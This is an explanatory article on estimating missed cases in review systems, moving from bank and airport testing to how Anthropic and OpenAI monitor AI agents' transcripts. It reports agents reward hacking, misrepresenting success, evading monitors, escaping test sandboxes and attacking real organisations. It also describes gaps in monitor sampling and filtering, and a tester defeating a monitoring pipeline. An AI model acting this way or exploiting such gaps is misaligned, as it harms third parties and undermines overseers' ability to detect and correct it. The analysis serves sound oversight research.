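Sampling more heavily near the threshold weakens the guarantee about low-scoring items. If a sample of 1,000 from the lower 980,000 items contains no misses, that group could still contain up to about 2,900, compared with about 1,000 if nearly the whole sample had come from it. An attack of a kind the machine has never learned to recognise may well score very low, and a sample taken only from near the threshold would never include it. Some of the sample should therefore always come from the lowest-scoring items.

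### Below-threshold testing at US Bank

Banks use a narrower version of this check, called below-threshold testing. Investigators look at a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert, and the bank counts how many deserved one.

Finding some bad cases there doesn't mean the threshold is wrong. At the 2.5% threshold in the earlier example, reviewers who recognise 80% of frauds would find fraud in nearly 2% of the cases just below it. The test is useful because it can reveal a share far higher than that.

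US Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, got such a result and stopped testing. The main account is the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018.

The bank monitored transactions with two tools. One scored every transaction each month for how unusual it was, and the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. The other tool applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of this period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

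From at least 2007, staff tested cases just below the caps on several rules and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report, which US banks must file with the government when they suspect a crime. By October 2009, they had tested 47 cases that year and filed reports on 17. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme described these results in a memo to the chief compliance officer, warned that a regulator could argue for investigating more alerts, and called the staff "stretched dangerously thin". The memo gave the share of cases that led to reports as 26%, although 17 out of 47 is 36%.

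By November 2011, the rates for four rules had averaged between 30% and 80% over the previous year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, puts the overall average at 50%. The bank's own investigators therefore thought about half of the cases they reviewed were worth reporting. A report records a suspicion rather than a proven crime, so these figures don't measure how much laundering the bank missed.

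Staff on the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts. The bank ended the tests in April 2012. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it. The employee who wrote the minutes deliberately left out the main reason for ending the tests, which was that they kept finding suspicious activity the bank wasn't going to investigate.

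A new officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013, staff replaced it with a score threshold set to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same number as before. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014. That year, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the caps and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them.

The bank later reviewed six-month periods of old transactions, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million. That is roughly one report for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% rate in the earlier tests. The two figures aren't fully comparable, partly because the later review also covered money transfers that the bank had never monitored. But we would expect a lower rate, since the tests looked only at cases right next to the threshold. Applying the 50% rate to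 everything below the threshold would have greatly exaggerated the number of misses.

#### The penalties

The Justice Department's settlement was $528 million and FinCEN's penalty was $185 million, though payments under the settlement counted towards the penalty. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) gives a combined total of $613 million across four agencies. FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer. While the caps were in place, the employee who managed the monitoring software had told a colleague that an independent check of it would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars.

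The test was cheap and gave a clear answer, and the people who ran it understood what it meant. But the managers who received the results would also have had to find the money for more investigators. It would be safer to also send such results to someone not responsible for that budget, such as an auditor or the regulator, who would ask questions if the test were stopped.

### Seeded cases at airports

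If old cases contain hardly any bad items, sampling them won't show how many a reviewer would catch. Seeded cases solve this because the organisation plants the bad items and so knows the answer in advance.

Airports have tested screeners for years with threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it and then learns that it was a test. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who catch too small a share of the projected images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

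At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one professional screeners rated how realistic 600 of the images were and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners judged far more images unrealistic when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than when it projected one into a bag (8%).

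Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons these screeners would catch. The score is better for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. But each screener's score needs to be based on many cases. Someone who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

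The score also covers only one step, recognising a threat on a screen, so a good score doesn't show that the rest of the checkpoint works. Covert testers who carry mock weapons through a checkpoint test the whole process, including body searches. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that US checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 such tests, or 96%. According to Fortune (2015), one tester set off a metal detector, and officers still failed to find the fake explosive taped to his back. These testers were trying to avoid detection, so 96% isn't the miss rate for ordinary passengers with forgotten pocketknives.

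#### Do they keep people attentive?

Seeded cases might also reduce misses directly, by making targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar-looking ones. In one experiment, they looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the displays. The researchers then mixed 50 seeded displays into 150 ordinary ones, with one letter in 80% of the seeded displays and the other in 20%.

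On the ordinary displays, students found the frequently seeded letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5% without seeding. Detection of the rarely seeded letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. False alarms did not increase. In another experiment, seeding did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in the seeded displays. This may be because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the tests, as eye tracking showed.

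Seeding therefore seems to make people better at finding what the organisation seeds, rather than more careful in general. A fraud team that plants only stolen-card cases shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting scams. The experiments also used simple letters and seeded a quarter of the displays, a rate that would take up far too much of most reviewers' time.

The evidence from airports is encouraging but less controlled. The same paper cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016, with later updates), a report by the US government's audit office, records that in 2017 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) considered the system an effective way to keep staff vigilant but a poor basis for designing their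 training.

#### When reviewers can tell

People can also recognise a test from clues that have nothing to do with the threat. The TSA used to have local staff run covert tests at their own airports. One small airport struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't know, and another relied on state and local government employees. In 2015, the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse. The TSA initially said this was because the local tests hadn't stayed secret. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

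Anyone who plants test cases, whether guns in luggage or synthetic attacks in AI agents' transcripts, should check whether reviewers can recognize them. One simple way is to ask reviewers afterwards which cases they think were tests. If they can pick out the tests before investigating, the score partly measures how well they spot tests. Building planted cases from real past misses should help, since those have already fooled someone.

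Seeded cases also need a hidden label that stops them before anyone blocks a card or calls the police. The same label should keep them out of the training data, or the machine may learn to recognise the organisation's tests.

Good tests can still be wasted, as they were at US Bank. Defense Daily reports that, starting in 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found through covert tests to the agency's process for fixing them. By September 2018, the agency had not formally resolved any of them.

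### When someone else finds the miss

Some misses are found because a victim complains, a journalist investigates or an outside researcher looks at the same events. These sources can reveal cases that no internal sample would, because they don't depend on the organisation's data or on its idea of what a bad case looks like.

US Bank had several such sources and made little use of them. Scott Tucker, a lender later convicted of racketeering and money laundering, took in more than $2 billion in revenue, most of which moved through accounts there. In April 2011, the monitoring system flagged an account linked to his brother. An analyst asked the branch about it, but a branch employee was reluctant to question such a valuable customer. With a deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report. Below-threshold testing couldn't have caught this miss, because the alert was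 above the threshold and the analyst had cleared it.

The bank had also received subpoenas about Tucker's businesses, but its anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate them. In 2010, staff had proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The officer in charge said this wasn't practical until there were people to do the work.

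News reports about Tucker in September 2011 led to a review. The prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, quotes an investigator who wrote that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of the accounts but filed no suspicious activity report until prosecutors served a subpoena in November 2013. By then, the bank had received another $176 million from the business.

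Employees' reports can also reveal misses. Until July 2014, US Bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, and its monitoring software didn't cover those transfers. Branch staff filled in forms about suspicious ones, but for years nobody investigated the forms that raised money-laundering concerns. A random sample of the software's unflagged transactions would have missed all the transfers, because they were never in the software.

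#### Why agreement proves little

Outside reports give only a tentative estimate of recall. If customers' complaints reveal 49 frauds and the pipeline had already caught 42 of them, its recall seems to be 42/49, or 86%.

That estimate is right only if the frauds that customers notice are as hard for the pipeline to catch as the rest. Suppose there were 200 frauds. Seventy were obvious, such as large purchases in a foreign country, and 130 were small and looked routine. The pipeline caught 60 of the obvious ones and customers noticed 49, with 42 in both groups. Neither the pipeline nor customers caught any of the other 130. The pipeline's true recall is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and 86% is its recall on only the obvious frauds.

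More complaints of the same sort wouldn't correct this. A better comparison would come from a source that identifies frauds in a different way, such as a list of stolen card numbers that police seize from a criminal. The list would include cards that thieves had used for small purchases, whether or not anyone had complained.

Disagreement is much easier to interpret. The seven complaints about frauds that the pipeline hadn't caught each identify a definite miss, and the organisation can trace each one to the stage where it was missed. The logs may not have recorded the relevant detail, the score may have been too low, or a reviewer may have cleared the case. The organisation can then search its old records for similar cases, as Anthropic did when it widened its search for incidents involving its AI agents in 2026. Such a search finds more examples of a known problem, so its count is a minimum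 for that problem and doesn't measure any others.

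## How are AI agents' transcripts reviewed today?

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own work, including safety research and training new models. An agent with access to this work could sabotage it, or do damage by accident while trying to finish a task. Companies therefore monitor agents' transcripts, and people examine a small share of what the monitors flag.

Most transcript review is offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about how they do this. Independent evaluators also review transcripts, mainly to check whether a test measured what it was supposed to.

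### From 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February. The pipeline had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the monitor. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least one in ten of the agent's code edits and commands, and each time it also looked at the other actions in the session. It raised about 10,000 flags a week.
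2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false positive.
3. A tool built on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts in stages.
4. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

The researcher therefore read about one transcript for every 500 flags. Reading everything wasn't realistic, because 10,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of about 125 full-time reviewers.

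People mostly received summaries, which carry the same risk described earlier for security incidents. If an agent quietly weakened a safety test and the change appeared in the summary as routine debugging, the researcher would have no reason to open the transcript.

Anthropic tested the monitor on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm it should catch:

| Synthetic attacks | Number | Share the monitor flagged |
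|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks, with tool results invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from trainees working with Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts that someone edited by hand to add an attack | 5 | 100% |

These are good results, but they cover only the first step. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't tested the filter. If the filter kept 80% of the attacks the monitor flagged, and the researcher recognised 80% of those, the 91% would fall to 58%. Neither figure covers any sessions the monitor never checked.

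The attacks may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because much of the material came from older and weaker models than the ones Anthropic was monitoring. The five edited transcripts were probably the most realistic, but a monitor that misses 45% of such attacks would still catch all five about one time in 20. Nobody had revised those five after seeing how a monitor responded, as a determined attacker might.

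Neither the monitor nor employees found any real action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about, but they found lesser problems, such as agents using login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. The researcher was therefore looking for something that had never been found, which is when people are most likely to miss it. Mixing some synthetic attacks into the 20 weekly transcripts would show whether the researcher was missing them.

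### Sampling rates in August

By the time of its August 2026 report, Anthropic had two monitors. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, read only what the agent produced. The other, based on the newer Opus 4.8, also read the prompt, which contains the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps. The prompt is useful because it can show whether the user asked for an action, such as deleting a folder.

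*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors checked. A scaffold is the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
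| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also read everything the first one flagged. It received roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds. People read about 50 transcripts a week, up from 20.

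It makes sense to check risky actions more often than harmless ones, but the lowest sampling rates are useful mainly for finding repeated mistakes. Suppose agents make the same mistake in 1,000 separate calls. A 0.2% sample would contain two of those calls on average and have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If an agent does something harmful only once, the chance is 1 in 500, so sampling at this rate will almost always miss it, however good the monitor is.

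These rates are already out of date. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

#### What the filter threw away

The August report also covered the second stage, which was missing from the February tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives.

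The filter may be worth having even if it discards most of the real cases. Suppose the monitor raises 10,000 flags each week, ten of them real, and reviewers can read 50 transcripts. If they picked 50 at random, they would see a real case about once every 20 weeks. A filter that keeps four of the ten real cases and one in 185 of the false flags leaves about 58 transcripts. Reviewers who read 50 of those would see three or four real cases every week.

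The six discarded cases are a bigger problem if they have something in common, as Mowshowitz also points out. Any behaviour that agents repeat will eventually reach a person if the filter discards real cases more or less at random, but a kind of case that it always discards will never reach anyone through this route. Anthropic could check for such a pattern by having someone read a sample of the filter's discards each week.

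Anthropic's monitors look for serious departures from what the user wanted, deception, deliberate sabotage, and attempts to weaken security or avoid oversight. Mowshowitz would add anything the monitor can't explain, because odd behaviour is worth understanding even if it proves harmless. With 50 review places a week, there seems to be room for a few unexplained cases. Reviewing them would help catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to list.

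A capable agent might also evade monitoring. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's pipeline and found several new weaknesses.

### OpenAI's monitor

When OpenAI described its monitoring system, the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. The monitor received the full conversation, including everything the agent had seen, its tool calls and its written reasoning.

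OpenAI's monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, assigned it a category and severity level, and alerted staff to the more serious cases, according to IT Brief Australia. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level, which is for rare cases such as an agent scheming coherently against the company. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI staff testing the system, as AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* also reports.

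OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's reviewers read. The two companies monitor different shares of their traffic but send a similar amount to human reviewers. At OpenAI, that amount depends on how "moderate" is defined.

So few alerts are hard to interpret. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one transcript in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%, and severe cases of agents evading monitors in about another 2%. The study counted behaviour such as merging code without authorisation.

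Two per cent is 400 times OpenAI's rate, but the agents and users were different, and OpenAI may have used a much stricter definition of severe. An agent's false report that its code works might count as severe for a user who relies on the code and as minor for a company looking for sabotage. Without examples of what each severity level includes, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agents behaved better or its monitor flagged less.

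#### Checking after the fact

A thirty-minute delay is short enough to catch some harms in time. If an agent weakens a safety experiment, the company has days or weeks to discover it before anyone relies on the result. But an agent can upload a confidential file in seconds. OpenAI hopes the monitor will eventually check actions before the agent carries them out.

In some high-risk settings, Anthropic already lets automated flags trigger action before a person reviews them. After its models reached real computer systems during tests in 2026, it built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic action is easy to justify here because a false positive only interrupts a test that staff can run again, which does much less harm than wrongly stopping a family's child benefit.

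#### One model checking another

A common objection to OpenAI's design is that a model may be a poor judge of a copy of itself. It might share the agent's blind spots or, if the model really were scheming, choose not to report it. An OpenAI researcher involved in the work agreed that this was a concern and said the company also runs other monitors, including older models, on every transcript.

That should help to the extent that the older models make different mistakes. An older monitor is less likely to share the agent's flaws but may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. Running several monitors and having a person read some of the transcripts on which they disagree seems better than choosing one.

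### What GovAI asked companies to publish

GovAI argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published enough for outsiders to judge how well its monitoring works. Anthropic had reported how many synthetic attacks its monitor flagged, but not how many of them got through the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught everything that employees flagged on their own. If employees notice only the obvious cases, that result doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtler ones.

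GovAI recommends that companies:

1. publish the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. publish the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. publish how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about.

GovAI made these recommendations before Anthropic's August report, which largely met the first by giving sampling rates and partly met the second by giving results for the filter. OpenAI's 99.9% figure also addresses the first, but only for coding agents.

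The third recommendation would fill the largest gap, because the published attack results cover only machines, not human reviewers. It may take little work, since OpenAI's deliberate tests already produced many of the moderate alerts that went to people. OpenAI could count how many of these test alerts the reviewers recognised as serious, if the reviewers didn't know which alerts were tests.

On the fourth, a company should measure the time until a person decides what to do. OpenAI's 30 minutes is the time until the monitor has reviewed an interaction, so it would not include a three-day wait for someone to open a flagged transcript.

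The fifth is the hardest to satisfy because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to copy. Editing real transcripts, as Anthropic did for five of its tests, seems the most promising method because only the attack has to be invented. It would be worth doing for a few hundred tests. Companies could also reuse examples of lesser misbehaviour that their monitors have already found.

Outsiders need an overall detection rate to judge whether a company's assurances are justified. Publishing all of this carries a risk, because future models may learn from public documents how often companies check on them. Anthropic withheld its most serious known weaknesses from the public version of its August report for a similar reason, but an overall detection rate reveals much less than a list of weaknesses.

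### Users who approve commands

Users, as well as monitors, check Anthropic's agents. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command that isn't on the user's list of allowed commands. The person who knows best what the agent is supposed to be doing therefore reviews each of these commands before it can do any harm.

Anthropic considers users' review of agents' actions weak in practice. Nearly all the commands users review are harmless, so users aren't very cautious. Most also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Employees still skim or read much of the code and many of the commands, so the check has some value.

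Users' lack of caution is understandable. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful and the agent asks for approval 50 times a day. The user would see one harmful command in 200 working days, and the other 9,999 requests would interrupt their work needlessly. This is the rare-target problem again, made harder because the reviewer is busy with something else and wants the agent to carry on.

Reducing the number of requests might change this, but asking users to be more careful probably won't. If harmless commands were approved automatically, the remaining requests would be more likely to matter, and users would have a reason to read them. Using an isolated environment, where mistakes can't do much damage, also reduces the need to ask.

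Another option is to have a classifier check the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. For its most autonomous internal uses of agents, Anthropic uses either these classifiers or isolated environments.

A classifier will sometimes allow a harmful command that an attentive user would have stopped, particularly when the harm depends on something the user knows but never typed. But the fair comparison is with how users actually behave when they are tired and have already answered dozens of requests. A company can test this by showing the classifier and users the same set of harmful commands, much as airports test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. Some users will also respond to constant requests by turning approval off altogether, which is worse than using any classifier.

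### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's clearest published example of reviewers getting flags wrong comes from training. Models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Each task, with its tools and grader, is called an environment. A flawed environment may allow reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward by cheating, for example by fooling the grader without doing the task.

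Anthropic checks environments before training and monitors what models do in them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported that the check before training had found many problems but missed some, and that nobody had measured how well it worked.

Automated monitors reviewed all the environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each flagged one, and by then teams were creating new environments faster than reviewers could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of these environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

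Even so, Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't say how often this happened or why. The reviewers may have been rushing to get through the growing backlog. Many of the monitors' other flags may also have been false, since Anthropic expects its work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise.

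To test the effects of training on exploitable environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that models had exploited in training or that a later review found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve it, including by attacking simulated computer systems and tampering with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models didn't misbehave as much.

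The experiment exaggerates the effect of a few mistaken dismissals, because its extra training used only flawed environments, whereas normal training mixes them with sound ones. But it does show why wrongly dismissing a flag does more harm than wrongly upholding one. The model may practise cheating thousands of times before anyone looks again, whereas a wrongly upheld flag only means that an engineer spends some time examining a sound task. A reviewer should therefore need strong evidence to dismiss a flag, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for doing so.

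A useful criterion would be whether the reviewer can give a written reason for judging an environment sound. A reviewer who can't may, like the security analysts described earlier, only be noticing that it looks like the others.

#### Feeding flags back into training

A fraud pipeline uses reviewers' decisions to retrain the detector, which is normally a good idea. With AI agents, a company could also train the agent itself by penalising whatever the monitor flags. The agent might then learn to behave better, or to avoid being flagged.

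Anthropic saw a mild version of this in February, while training its Mythos Preview model. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments.

Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide what it is really doing. In 2026 it found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is only useful while the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing, so a company that trains against its monitor's flags could end up with fewer flags because the monitor has become less able to detect problems.

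### When people read the transcripts

Human readers seem to improve detection. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic tried to pick out three sabotaging models from a group that also included harmless ones. An automated agent working alone identified one of the three. Together, the agent and a human auditor identified all three with more than 97% confidence and didn't accuse any of the harmless models.

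A person found the evidence that exposed the other two by reading transcripts that the machine had marked as possibly concerning. The machine had selected the right material but had not identified its significance. This is encouraging for pipelines in which machines choose what people read.

Three saboteurs are too few to estimate how often this would work, and the task was easier than routine monitoring. The auditor had many transcripts from each model, and one or two revealing ones might be enough to identify a saboteur. Saboteurs also made up a substantial share of the models in the exercise, whereas the researcher who reads Anthropic's weekly transcripts has no reason to expect any.

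Reading a transcript closely also doesn't always reveal why an agent acted as it did. In one case OpenAI published, an automated script had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with instructions to delete security keys, as if it were trying to manipulate the user. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. They all knew what the agent had written, but the right response depends on why it wrote it.

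When investigating cases that reviewers have escalated, Anthropic puts more staff on major problems and is less likely to pursue rare ones with no clear route to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an early sign of something serious might well look rare and minor. Anthropic hasn't tested how good the investigations are, and it expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour more reliably than subtle cases without clear proof.

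### How evaluators build a scanner

Organisations that test AI models read transcripts for a different reason, which is to check whether a score means what it seems to mean. An agent might fail a test because a tool was missing, or pass because it found the answer online. An early example of this work is *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025), which examined what agents based on nine models did in 71 cybersecurity tasks.

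Evaluators automate much of this reading with scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for a particular pattern. A company's monitor is a kind of scanner. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out how to build one and check that it works. They come from the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, METR and several other organisations, and they illustrate each step with a scanner for refusals:

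1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers had given agents 40 cybersecurity challenges, ten times each, and wanted to know whether the results were valid.
2. **Prepare the transcripts.** They put them in a database and removed incomplete runs.
3. **Explore them.** Scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the failures. In several, the agent had called a necessary step too dangerous or had stopped halfway.
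4. **Refine the question.** "Are these results valid?" became "How often did the agent refuse?"
5. **Build the scanner.** A language model sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.
6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled a set of transcripts and compared the labels with the scanner's.
7. **Use the results.** Evaluators could, for example, rerun the tests in which an agent had refused.

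The third step is easy to skip, but it changed the conclusion here. Some of the agents had declined to try the tasks, and anyone who saw only the scores would have thought that the agents couldn't do them.

Dubois and colleagues recommend selecting some transcripts deliberately and others at random. Good candidates for deliberate selection include runs that barely passed, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some.

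#### Getting the scanner to work

The researchers' first scanner searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words. A language model could recognise a refusal however the agent had phrased it.

It also made mistakes that a keyword search never would. On the first small batches, it sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. The researchers fixed this by making clear in the instructions where the transcript ended. Scanners of this kind can also report things that aren't in the transcript, and they tend to overlook details in the middle of long transcripts.

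As remedies, the guide recommends having the scanner explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the passage it relies on. It also recommends splitting long transcripts into pieces and adding an "other" category so the scanner can flag cases nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz suggests something similar to this category for Anthropic's monitors.

Citations are especially useful when a person will check the result. A reviewer can look up a cited line in seconds, but might need half an hour to find it in a long transcript with only a score as a guide. Citations could also make the summaries in a company's pipeline safer, although they can't help when a summary leaves something out.

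#### How closely scanners and people agreed

On 400 labelled transcripts, the refusal scanner's verdicts were almost identical to the researcher's. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, was 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. The scanner chose the same one of the four categories as the researcher 99.0% of the time, so they disagreed on about four transcripts.

Agreement rarely gets much better than this, and we shouldn't expect the same for other behaviour. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so Dubois and colleagues thought one labeller was enough. For more subjective judgments, such as whether an answer was harmful, they recommend several labellers, because people will disagree. Labellers should judge the transcripts before seeing the scanner's verdicts, for the same reasons that a reviewer should judge a video before seeing a detector's score.

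The paper is also unclear about which model achieved the result. It names GPT-5 as the scanner but then gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. That would matter because the guide advises validating the whole setup again whenever the model changes. Anthropic replaced its monitor's model at least once between February and August, so its 91% applies to a system it no longer uses.

The researchers improved their definitions after looking at the validation results. Some agents had abandoned a task by claiming that it couldn't be solved, and the researchers now counted this as an indirect refusal. They then ran the scanner on the same transcripts again. This is a good way to improve a scanner, but the second score is not an independent test, which would require transcripts they hadn't used to adjust the scanner.

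Validation also has to include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, because checking only flagged ones measures precision but not how many cases the scanner missed. A few hundred transcripts will contain plenty of examples of common behaviour such as refusal, but probably none of sabotage. To validate a sabotage scanner, evaluators therefore have to use synthetic cases or first run a broader scanner to find more candidates.

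## What did the 2026 investigations of AI agent incidents show?

In July 2026, Anthropic found in its own records that its AI agents had caused serious harm by breaking into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had failed to notice the break-ins for up to three months.

### The search of 141,006 runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped running the tests the same day after seeing signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three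 incidents. None of the affected organisations had detected the activity.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Each of the six lasted at least ten hours, so people could have read only a tiny fraction of the records. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

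That search missed a fourth incident, another break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 during a January test. The test's transcript wasn't among the 141,006 searched, and readers couldn't tell from the reported "three incidents in 141,006 runs" that any were missing. Staff noticed the gap in August, only because they had to gather transcripts again to share with METR and came across a set of tests that had also had internet access.

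### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. People would have needed about 4.6 million hours to review them at half an hour each.

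The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That's reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from environments that the same company had built, so they are a poor guide to how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

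The first stage passed Claude only the transcripts that showed signs of internet access, so Claude could not find harm in the rest. This was a sensible way to discard 98% of the material in a search about internet access, but the result doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning it mostly blamed the test setup rather than the models' tendencies. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this and thought the belief was arguably reasonable given the prompt.

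By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It still found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

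| Model | What it did | July reading | September reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Knew the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise | Also failed to check whether it had permission |
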